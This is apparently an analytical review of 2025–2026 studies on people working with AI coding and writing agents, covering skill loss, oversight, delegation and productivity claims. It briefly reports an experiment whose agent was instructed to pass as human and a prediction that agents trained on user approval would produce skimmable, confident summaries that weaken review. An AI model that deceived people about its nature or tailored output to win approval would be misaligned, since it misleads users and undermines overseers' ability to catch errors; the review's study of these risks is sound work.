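Data analysis can contain errors that no software test would catch. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. They thought aloud as they worked.

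The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. Participants had to construct a stand-in, and the agent tended to do this badly. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings and little email as a likely leaver, then train a model to predict those labels from meetings and email. Data scientists call this error label leakage. The model would be highly accurate because it had relearned the agent's own rule, but that accuracy would not measure how well it predicts who actually leaves.

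Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw, which none of the 11 people noticed. Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices by self-rated data-science experience. The flaw appeared in the models of four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices.

Participants who made more of the decisions themselves finished less of the required work (a correlation of -0.59) but understood it better (0.73). Those who understood their work well had completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. Two designers submitted complete notebooks (documents that combine code, results and text) but scored zero when the researchers tested their understanding. Some participants asked the agent to review its own work, and two of them got full marks for completeness without discovering the leakage.

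The paper's abstract also reports that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Solutions scored 62% for validity among people with high understanding and 51% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance, and the paper reports no significant link between delegation and validity. People who did not finish also had fewer chances to make errors, such as training a circular model. Ma and colleagues left out the items that did not apply, but this does not show how valid the careful participants' models would have been if they had finished.

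Experts scored 51% on understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to several subagents, which are agents that the main agent directs, and ran out of time to review the result. Only two people noticed or deliberately avoided the leakage. Both were experienced data scientists, so expertise appears to have made it possible, but not likely, for people to catch the error.

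This study cannot show that delegation causes poor understanding or that expertise prevents it. Participants chose how much to delegate, and those who delegated the most may have known the least or cared the least about the exercise. Experts also tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51), and 20 people are too few to separate the effects of expertise and trust. The time limit may also have kept careful participants from finishing, since the original assessment allowed several days.

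Participants also missed errors in two later exercises, where they reviewed a plan and a notebook without AI, so the agent does not fully explain the missed errors. Seventy percent spotted that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted a tool. Nobody caught the error that required comparing the text with the number behind it. The text discussed a negative correlation, but the figure was -0.005, which is practically zero.

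People's views of AI and of themselves were again poor predictors of how well they did and how involved they were. Those who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. But they had been describing their usual work, where they may know enough to be more involved.

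### Learning a programming library with AI

If knowledge helps people catch an agent's errors, it matters whether they still learn it when AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized trial. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

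In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as Anthropic describes it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.

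The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The comparison probably understates the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can work out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to do this by having to fix the errors they ran into. They had not planned this comparison, but it concerns the skill a programmer needs when an agent's code is wrong.

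They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
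| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. The 86% comes from only two people. Participants chose their own approach, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who wants to understand the library will ask more questions and may also score higher for other reasons.

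There are other reasons for caution. In the first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what participants would remember a month later. The trial also tested a chatbot rather than a coding agent. Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect on learning, which is plausible because people using them need to write and read less.

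Results from other trials conflict on whether AI harms learning. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 consultants in which ChatGPT raised scores on data-science tasks outside their skills. The trial detected no improvement in their ability to answer technical questions without it afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two other, conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores among 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores), and most of the gain lasted a week. Trials with 1,222 participants in total found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations.

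In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than people who asked for finished answers. That agrees with Shen and Tamkin, but again the participants chose how to use the AI. Researchers could test whether the type of help caused the difference by randomly giving some people an assistant that only explains and others one that only writes code.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

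Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions used a much larger sample but no random assignment. Besides attributing decisions, the AI model that read the transcripts rated how well each user knew the task and judged whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, also required hard evidence such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

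Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, among other things. Knowing the subject seems to have mattered more than working as a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

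The ratings also have some circularity, because the model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly could make its user look more expert.

Verified success is also a poor measure of silent errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants handed over flawed code that had passed its checks, and they were usually highly confident in it. A transcript of that work could easily count as a verified success. The Claude Code sessions are therefore evidence that knowledgeable people get more done with an agent, but weaker evidence that they catch more of its hidden mistakes. Experts in the hiring task got less done than novices, but they had half an hour, while Claude Code users had no such limit.

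A much larger experiment may clarify how expertise affects what people gain from AI. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to work without AI, with a weaker set of models or with a stronger one. The employees had seven hours for 14 programming tasks in August 2026. The researchers predicted that AI would be more helpful to people who already knew more about coding. The registry entry does not yet include results.

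When results appear, they will concern partly visible errors, because participants see how many hidden tests their code passes but not which ones. The comparison between experts and novices will also need care, because the researchers randomized access to AI but could not randomize expertise. They gave every employee without coding skills some form of AI, and they assume that such employees would score zero without it.

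### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, so a person has to supervise it as it runs. That person must follow what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to recognize a mistake. But the more the agent does, the less the person practises the work, and approval fatigue makes oversight harder still. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. Operators have to take over when the machine fails, using skills they had little chance to practise while it was working.

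Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the damage worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train their agents on it. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training would lead agents to produce more of them, and users' reviews would become even weaker. None of the experiments above tested this prediction.

Shen and Tamkin's trial supports part of the argument, since people with AI learned less about the code they were responsible for, especially about debugging. But none of them had used Trio before, so the trial didn't test whether AI erodes skills people already have. To test that, researchers would have to follow experienced people for months, with and without agents, and give both groups the same flawed work to check.

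The closest evidence does not suggest that using agents wears down existing skills. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often used agents did not catch fewer silent defects than those who used them less. This is a weak test, because 36 people are too few to reveal a modest decline, and frequent users may have had better judgement to begin with.

The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" is also wrong about which activity does the harm. In the Trio trial, the people who scored low were those who had AI write or repair their code, while people who asked it about the code did as well as those who worked alone. If the way they used AI caused that difference, the harm comes from delegating without trying to understand the result, and careful oversight may preserve skill.

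Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The jump from 28% to 51% in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can adapt quickly, but those participants had just learned which of their solutions had failed. A programmer who approves a silent error at work may not hear about it for months, if ever.

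One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose would supply that feedback. An organization could plant known errors in an agent's output and tell reviewers which ones they missed. This looks more promising than their suggestion of tracking how long people spend on each review, because review time depends partly on whether there was an error to fix. But someone has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before the work goes into use, and an employer could use the results to rate its staff, a danger that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

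## Code completion, autonomous agents and assistants that speak first

An agent that does more of the work may leave its user with less understanding, but it may also let them finish tasks they couldn't have managed with a simpler tool. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) studied both effects with 20 students in April and May 2025. Each student spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the user types and answers questions in a chat panel, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a coding agent, in random order. All the students used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used an agent before. Three quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience.

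Each student did two tasks of the same type, one with each tool. Some collected and analysed data from the web, such as home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii. Others fixed a bug in a scientific Python library or added a feature to a plotting library, such as a function that switches any chart to dark mode. OpenHands had already failed to solve the data and bug-fixing problems on its own, so a person had something to contribute.

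### More correct solutions in about the same time

| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| User's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The rate of correct solutions differed by 35 percentage points (p = 0.02), or about 12 people compared with 5. Nobody solved either data problem with Copilot. Bug fixing was the hardest type of task, and the agent saved the least time on it.

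The halved effort is less certain. For OpenHands, the researchers counted only the time between the agent stopping and starting again, which leaves out any effort people spent reading along while it worked. They also compared only correct solutions, which came from different numbers of people and partly from different problems. The students had nothing else to do while the agent ran, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there".

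Part of the agent's advantage probably came from setting up the software. With Copilot, students worked on their own computers and had to install the right versions of Python and its packages, which took one of them about eight minutes. OpenHands ran in a web application that the researchers supplied, and installed what it needed itself. That helps on an unfamiliar project, but programmers who work on the same code every day have usually done the setup already.

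The experiment also provides little evidence about code completion, because students mostly got their code by asking for it in Copilot's chat panel. The panel also had an agent mode that could choose files and propose commands for the user to accept. Three of the four researchers held positions at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Asking the agent what it had done

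With both tools, students began by pasting the task instructions into the chat. With Copilot, they then ran the code themselves, copied any error messages back into the chat and ran the commands Copilot suggested. Some had to add details about the project because Copilot had too little context. With OpenHands, they rarely mentioned set-up or error messages. They told the agent to run the code and reported faults in the result, such as a dark mode that would not switch back.

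Students also had to ask what had changed. One asked which folder the changes were in, and another asked whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. A third had not expected ten new files of more than a thousand lines each.

In the survey afterwards, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. This result could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Chen and colleagues did not test participants' understanding. One student said Copilot's bad code and errors had helped them follow the changes. This fits the trial with the Trio library, in which people without AI seemed to learn debugging by fixing the errors they ran into.

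Students found the agent, OpenHands, less mentally demanding than Copilot and felt that it let them do things they couldn't do before. They solved more than twice as many tasks with it, but they were not clearly more satisfied and, on balance, preferred to keep using Copilot (p = 0.04). Habit may explain some of this, since they used Copilot every week and were new to OpenHands.

### A suggestion after five idle seconds

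Copilot's chat and OpenHands both wait for a request. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a chat assistant that also offers help unasked. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could read the user's code. Its suggestions appeared in the chat panel as one-line summaries that the user could open or ignore.

The standard version followed these timing rules:

- If the user stopped working for five seconds, it made suggestions, but only if 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or chat message.
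- It stayed silent while the user was typing in the chat or looking at an earlier suggestion.
- If the user went back to coding before the suggestions were ready, it dropped them.
- If the user ran code that produced an error, it made suggestions at once.

The researchers chose the two intervals after a pilot with four people. In the main experiment, 65 students each programmed for 20 minutes with one of three versions and for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant that only answered questions.

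| Version | How it differed | Gain in tests passed over ordinary chat | Preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Three suggestions at a time | 18% | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview | Could also show a suggestion as an edit to the user's code | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | Five suggestions at a time, with a wait of only five seconds | 12% | 47% |

All three gains were larger than chance would readily explain. Students called the persistent version distracting and annoying but passed more tests with it than with ordinary chat. They opened more of its suggestions than users of the standard version (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences could be due to chance. The persistent version lacked some of the instructions that guided the other two, so the frequency of its suggestions may not be the only reason students disliked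 it.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the ordinary chat assistant could not see the user's code, and one student found it "pretty useless" for that reason. The gains may therefore come from the assistant knowing what the user is working on, whether or not it speaks first. Separating the two effects would have required an assistant that could read the code but waited for a question.

### An agent that edits code without showing itself

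*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison, because all three versions of its assistant used GPT-4 with the same basic instructions. PromptOnly acted only when the user sent a message or wrote a comment in the code. CodeGhost sent messages and edited the code unasked, but gave no sign of where it was working. Codellaborator also acted unasked, but it had its own cursor in the file and a small label showing its status, such as "Thinking...". It also highlighted new code for five seconds and let users attach conversations to particular lines.

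The two unprompted versions could step in when the user finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment, kept some code selected for 15 seconds or did nothing for 30 seconds. The model then decided whether to act. Each time the user ignored an offer made after a pause, the agent waited 30 seconds longer before the next one.

Eighteen computer science students used every version, each for a different small program, such as an event scheduler or a budget tracker.

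| Average | PromptOnly | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Aware of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Students took in each response faster when the agent acted unasked, which Pu and colleagues attribute to well-timed help. Some of the unprompted messages may simply have been quicker to read, since in many of them the agent only acknowledged that the student had finished a block of code and asked whether they wanted more help. The average task took just under 17 minutes, with no significant difference between versions.

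Pu and colleagues also conclude that showing the agent's presence reduced disruption. Average disruption was lower with Codellaborator, the visible agent, than with CodeGhost, the invisible one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.131), as could the difference in awareness. The experiment does show that both unprompted versions disrupted people more than PromptOnly did, and that people lost track of what the invisible agent was doing. One student said its unannounced edits made the collaboration chaotic. The visible agent could also be exasperating, and four students found its presence distracting.

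The better evidence concerns timing. The agent stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with it 212 times, ignored it or failed to notice it 138 times, and were disrupted 48 times. They engaged most often after pasting several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Stepping in after a comment was risky, though, because some people wrote comments as notes to themselves and did not expect an answer.

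Pauses were a poor cue for the assistant to speak. Students said that when they stopped typing they were usually thinking, and that they wanted to get stuck first and then ask for help. This counts against using five idle seconds as the cue, as *Need Help?* did, although students in that study liked the standard version. A one-line summary in a side panel may be easier to ignore than a message from an agent that also edits the file.

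Pu and colleagues found that 33% of disruptions happened while students were writing planned features, though they describe this as most of them. That stage also accounted for 38% of all interactions, so it was no more prone to disruption than the rest of the work. Debugging was less prone to disruption, with 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions, perhaps because someone whose program has just failed has already stopped and is looking for an explanation.

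### How professionals kept control in 2025

Students with a set task and a time limit may work differently from professionals. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use agents on work they chose themselves and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' professional experience. "Vibe" in the title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an AI's code without reviewing it carefully.

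The developers gave their agents short assignments. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the typical developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. One wrote a three-step plan for a new feature, naming the files and functions involved, then told the agent to do only the first step. Survey respondents reported having to change the agent's code about half the time.

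Their views on what to delegate were fairly consistent. Among those who mentioned simple tasks, 33 considered agents suitable and 1 did not. For complex tasks, 3 considered them suitable and 16 did not. For work that depends on knowledge of the business, 2 considered them suitable and 15 did not. Nobody said that agents could replace human decisions.

The title overstates the case a little. Nine of the 13 observed developers carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working in their own field. Three who were working outside their field let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read the code. They watched what it did and checked whether the program worked, which would not reveal the silent defects that so many programmers missed in *Looks Fine to Me*. The developers knew that researchers were watching them. The survey went to people active in AI projects on GitHub,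 the code-sharing site, and about 6% replied. Most importantly, Huang and colleagues did not measure whether close control produced better software.

### What developers hand over in 2026

Agents have become much more capable since these studies. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) attribute the faster adoption of agents to a jump in reliability in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The distinction between code completion tools and agents has also become less clear. GitHub Copilot, for example, was the agent in the hiring-task experiment with data scientists.

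Ververs and colleagues first analysed what four prominent early adopters had written about working with agents in 2025, then surveyed developers in August and September 2026. They kept answers from 242 people and classed 171 of them as agent users, who worked with coding agents at least monthly and named at least one tool the researchers consider agentic. The survey asked who should do each of 19 kinds of work. Some of the agent users' answers follow.

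| Work | Mostly or only the human | About equally | Mostly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
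| Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Making throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

In 2025 the early adopters kept four of these jobs for themselves: setting a task's goal, choosing the relevant information, splitting up the work and judging whether a change was ready to ship. By 2026 the survey's agent users on average treated choosing the information and splitting up the work as shared, but still left the goal and the final judgment to people. Nearly everyone still held developers accountable for an agent's mistakes.

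That looks like a shift towards the agent, but the evidence for a change over time is weak. Four well-known programmers writing blog posts are hard to compare with a few hundred survey respondents, 63% of whom worked in Germany. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts and do not claim that the sample is representative. They also asked who *should* do the work, so the answers describe people's ideals at least as much as their habits.

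The rows on review and shipping show that most agent users want a human to make the final decision, but many would have an agent do much of the review that decision depends on. One respondent described getting bored with reading the agent's code and eventually just accepting the agent's claim that it works.

How closely people want to work with an agent also depends on the task. Among agent users, 34% preferred working through the task with the agent to dividing the labour when it was a familiar change that was easy to check, compared with 78% when it was unfamiliar and had subtle requirements. Working together is a sensible response to the problem the three observed developers faced in 2025, though it requires continuous attention.

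### Several agents at once

The students who waited for OpenHands had one agent and one task. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found that waiting had become a distinct part of the job. They observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each and analysed 102 discussions on Reddit from May to August 2026. While an agent worked, some developers planned the next assignment or supervised another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube.

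Waiting time can change an agent's value a good deal. In the 2025 comparison, a correct solution took 27.9 minutes but only 12.5 minutes of the student's own time. One person could in principle run two such agents at once, if the agents never needed attention at the same moment and switching between them took no time or effort. More reliable agents would need attention less often, so one person could run more of them, but somebody would still have to understand the work each additional agent produced.

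Developers in the Reddit discussions dealt with this partly by planning in more detail. Some said a good plan let agents run for days without interruption. Others had one agent write the code and another review it, often using models from different companies, hoping they would have different blind spots. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function by hand to keep a picture of the code in mind.

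Some also used hooks, small programs that run automatically at a set point in an agent's work. One developer's hook ran the most relevant test after every edit and immediately reported any failure to the agent. The assistant in *Need Help?* similarly stepped in straight after an error, but it interrupted the programmer rather than an agent.

People still need to hear from their agents sometimes. One developer set up a link between two agents that froze and sent an alert if anything odd happened. A respondent to Ververs and colleagues wanted agents to present their evidence, assumptions and a few important decisions at checkpoints, and disliked questions that the agent could have answered by reading the code. Pu and colleagues' findings on good moments to interrupt may not apply here, because their agent watched one person editing one file, where running the program marked a natural break.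 A developer supervising four agents may have no such break, or may reach one with the first agent just as the second needs help.

The Reddit evidence cannot show how common any of these habits are. Park and colleagues used a model to select the discussions with the most material about supervision, so people who supervise their agents elaborately are probably overrepresented. They say researchers still need to test whether the habits work, for instance whether more planning reduces later corrections or review by a second agent improves the code.

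The three studies of professional practice also don't retest the earlier experiments. The gap between 25% and 60% was measured with early-2025 models and people using an agent for the first time. It might widen with a stronger agent or narrow with a stronger copilot, and on easier tasks both could succeed nearly every time. A repeat with current tools would need harder problems, experienced agent users and enough other work to fill the waiting time. It would also need to test how well people understood the finished code, since the 2025 comparison relied on their own impressions.

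## People and AI agents producing advertisements together

Most of those programmers gave an agent a job and waited for the result. In Ju and Aral's experiment, a person and an agent worked on the same advertisement at the same time and could chat while they worked. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, covers 2,234 people in the United States. Ju and Aral randomly assigned 1,258 of them to work with an AI agent and the other 976 to work with another person.

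Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. Each ad had an image, a headline, a main text and a description. Teams worked on Pairit, a platform that Ju and Aral built, with the ad on the left of the screen and a chat panel on the right. They could use one of seven stock images or generate a new one with DALL-E 3. Participants earned $9 and could win a $100 prize. Making more ads raised their chances of winning, unless the ads were poor.

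The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Every ten seconds the platform gave it the current ad, the chat so far and a record of its own actions. The agent then chose whether to send a message, rewrite any part of the text, pick or generate an image, or wait. Only the person could submit a finished ad. The researchers instructed the agent to pass as human and to consult its partner before changing anything.

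### What "50% more per worker" means

The paper's best-known result is that people working with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people working with another person. Only people count as workers in this comparison, so the number of ads is halved for a two-person team but not for a person paired with an agent.

| Average | Two people | One person and an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per team | 7.62 | 5.78 |
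| Ads per person | 3.85 | 5.78 |

(The final sample has slightly fewer than two people per human pair, so 3.85 is not exactly half of 7.62.)

Teams of one person and one agent made 24% fewer ads than teams of two people. At these rates, 100 people would make about 385 ads if they worked in pairs and 578 if each worked with an agent.

The experiment does not show how much the agent added, because nobody worked alone. If a person alone would have made four ads in 40 minutes, the agent added almost two. But if a person alone would have made six, the agent slowed its partner down slightly, and the 50% figure reflects the inefficiency of putting two people on one small ad. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap. They argue that the agent partly replaced a second person, citing earlier studies in which AI helped people who worked alone.

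The platform also made it hard for two people to work twice as fast as one, because it held only one ad at a time, so partners could not work on separate ads, and both had to confirm each submission. A person working with an agent could submit without anyone else's confirmation. However, the researchers excluded 83 human-human sessions, 14% of the total, because one partner had dropped out. That probably favours the human pairs, since an agent never drops out.

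### Better text, weaker images, similar clicks

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads from 1 to 7. Ads made with an agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The published margins of error are too small because they account for several ratings of the same ad but not for several ads by the same team. The difference in text is large enough that this hardly matters, but the difference in images is less certain.

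Human pairs may have scored lower on text partly because they left more of it blank, as well as because their writing was weaker. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and people with an agent completed each part of the text about 15 to 17 percentage points more often. Ju and Aral use those completion rates to show that the extra ads were not half-finished.

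Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was poor at judging which images would catch the eye, while two people could argue over images until they agreed on one. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a current model might well do better.

The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in January and February 2025. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The ads made with an agent did about as well as the others. Their click rate was about 1% lower in relative terms, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% lower to 4% higher. Each click cost about 12 cents more, against an average of $7.53, a difference that chance could also easily explain. A large difference in click rate is therefore unlikely, although each ad received only about four clicks.

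Ju and Aral's estimates suggest that the results were similar because the advantage in text was too small for this experiment to detect its effect on clicks. An extra point for text went with a click rate about 3.5% higher, so an advantage of 0.32 points would raise clicks by only about 1%. Ju and Aral instead argue that better text and worse images cancelled each other out, but they found no detectable link between image quality and the click rate. The abstract reports that better images lowered the cost per click, but the main text describes that result as marginal. X's software chose who saw each ad, and the experiment did not randomize quality, so none of these links is firm evidence of cause.

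### More messages and fewer edits

During the 40 minutes, people working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. (The paper's conclusion gives 62%, apparently from a different baseline.) A larger share of their messages were about the task, such as requests for a picture of someone professional at a desk. People in human pairs used more of their messages for apologies, encouragement and small talk. A language model sorted the messages into these categories.

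The agent wrote 58% of the text in human-agent teams. In human pairs, the partner's share averages 50% by definition, because each person is the other's partner, so the shift towards delegation was a modest eight percentage points. The software attributed any addition of more than ten characters at once to the agent, so text that a person pasted in would also have counted as the agent's.

Some of this change comes from the agent's instructions. The researchers told it to ask before acting, make suggestions and prompt a partner who fell silent. People send more messages when they have to answer an agent's questions, and an agent built to act first and report afterwards might have led people to send far fewer.

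Participants were not told until the end whether their partner was a human or an AI agent, but 94.5% of those with an agent believed their partner was an AI, as did about 43% of those with a human. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because an answer at the midpoint of the scale counted as believing the partner was an AI. People who recognized the agent sent more messages and kept more of them on task. But only about 60 people failed to recognize it, and they may have differed in other ways, such as having less experience with chatbots.

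According to the paper's abstract, task-focused messages "produced" higher productivity with an agent, but the estimated difference is small. Among people with an agent, those whose share of task-focused messages was ten percentage points higher made about 0.05 more ads. Among human pairs, the same difference went with 0.42 fewer ads, while more social messages went with more ads. Small talk may help two strangers coordinate, or pairs who get on well may chat more and work faster. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because people chose how to write to their partners.

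The logs also show that people handed more of the work to the agent as they saw what it could do. After someone praised the agent's work, its share of the writing over the next few minutes was 6.6 percentage points higher than in the minutes before. Praise between two people had no such effect.

### Ads that resembled one another

Ads made with an agent were also more alike. Ju and Aral measured this with software that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged each group's numbers and measured how far each ad was from its group's average. Ads made with an agent were roughly a third closer to their group's average, and people who delegated more produced more typical ads.

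Human pairs left more fields blank, which may again explain part of the measured difference in variety. An ad with only a headline will look unusual beside complete ones.

The loss of variety is easy to miss because no single user sees it. Each person with an agent got slightly better text, but the think tank got less varied ads to choose from. That hardly matters to an organization that needs one decent ad, but it matters more to one that tests hundreds to find the few that do unusually well. In the experiment with car parts, people who let a model write up their ideas also ended up with less varied ideas.

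Ju and Aral propose, but have not tested, having people brainstorm without AI before an agent carries out their ideas. Another proposal is to give different users agents with different personalities. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) cites an experiment by Wan and Kalman in which varied AI personas removed the loss of variety. But the agents on Pairit already had 32 different personalities, and the ads still converged. There was no comparison group whose agents all had the same personality, so it is impossible to tell whether the variation helped.

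### Agents with assigned personalities

The second paper is about those personalities. It uses data from the same sessions as the first, covering the 1,258 people who worked with an agent and the 7,266 ads they made. It is therefore not an independent check on the first paper, although it is sometimes described as a companion experiment.

Participants first took a ten-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Ju and Aral randomly set each trait to high or low in the agent's instructions. They then tested whether the effect of each agent trait on ad quality depended on each of the person's traits, which makes 25 pairings. The table lists the effects on individual ratings that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

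| People higher in | Did relatively better when the agent was high in | Did relatively worse when the agent was high in |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion (text) | Conscientiousness (text, images, likelihood of a click) |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness (text), openness (images) | Agreeableness (text) |
| Openness | Conscientiousness (text) | Agreeableness (text) |
| Agreeableness | None | Extraversion (text), openness (images) |
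| Neuroticism | None | Conscientiousness (likelihood of a click) |

No simple rule fits. Matching similar personalities helped in two cases, but so did two mixed pairings, and other mixed pairings did harm.

The largest effect, for extraverted people with conscientious agents, was a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people at opposite ends of the extraversion scale. For two people one standard deviation apart in extraversion, the effect of a conscientious agent would differ by only about 0.08 standard deviations, or 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. The abstract's claim that extraverted people with conscientious agents produced the lowest-quality ads goes beyond this estimate, which shows that a conscientious agent was worse for extraverts than for introverts but doesn't rank the teams.

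The 25 pairings and four quality scores (text, image, likelihood of a click and their average) gave 100 estimates, about five of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Ju and Aral used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results they report. The three largest effects pass it easily, with adjusted p-values of 0.002 or less, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Smaller effects that only just passed are less certain.

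The result is puzzling because the personality instructions changed the agents so little. The researchers measured signs of each trait in the agents' messages, such as exclamation marks for extraversion and asking permission for agreeableness. Agents told to be high in a trait differed from those told to be low by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked one of each at random, the high one would show more of the trait about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Perhaps the instructions affected something these markers missed. In the chat logs for the three most harmful pairings, the agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more, which could have let weak ideas through. But after statistical correction, none of the pairings had a significant effect on how people rated the teamwork.

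Ju and Aral also estimate that the largest pairing effect would produce about 2.7% more clicks. They projected this figure by multiplying the effect on ratings by the link between text ratings and clicks. They accept that nobody could have fully predicted which pairings would help, and that these may depend on the model. For a convincing test, researchers would have to specify the good and bad pairings in advance and try them on new people.

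Earlier accounts stated the findings more strongly. According to MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI*, men did better with agreeable agents and women with neurotic ones, and extraverted agents helped Latin American workers but hindered East Asian ones. The later paper treats differences by country of origin as exploratory. Ju and Aral told MIT Sloan that the effects were strong enough to found a company on. Their company, Pairium, sells AI personalization and, as *Pairit* (2026) discloses, maintains the platform, so Ju and Aral have a commercial interest in the finding that personality matters.

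### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

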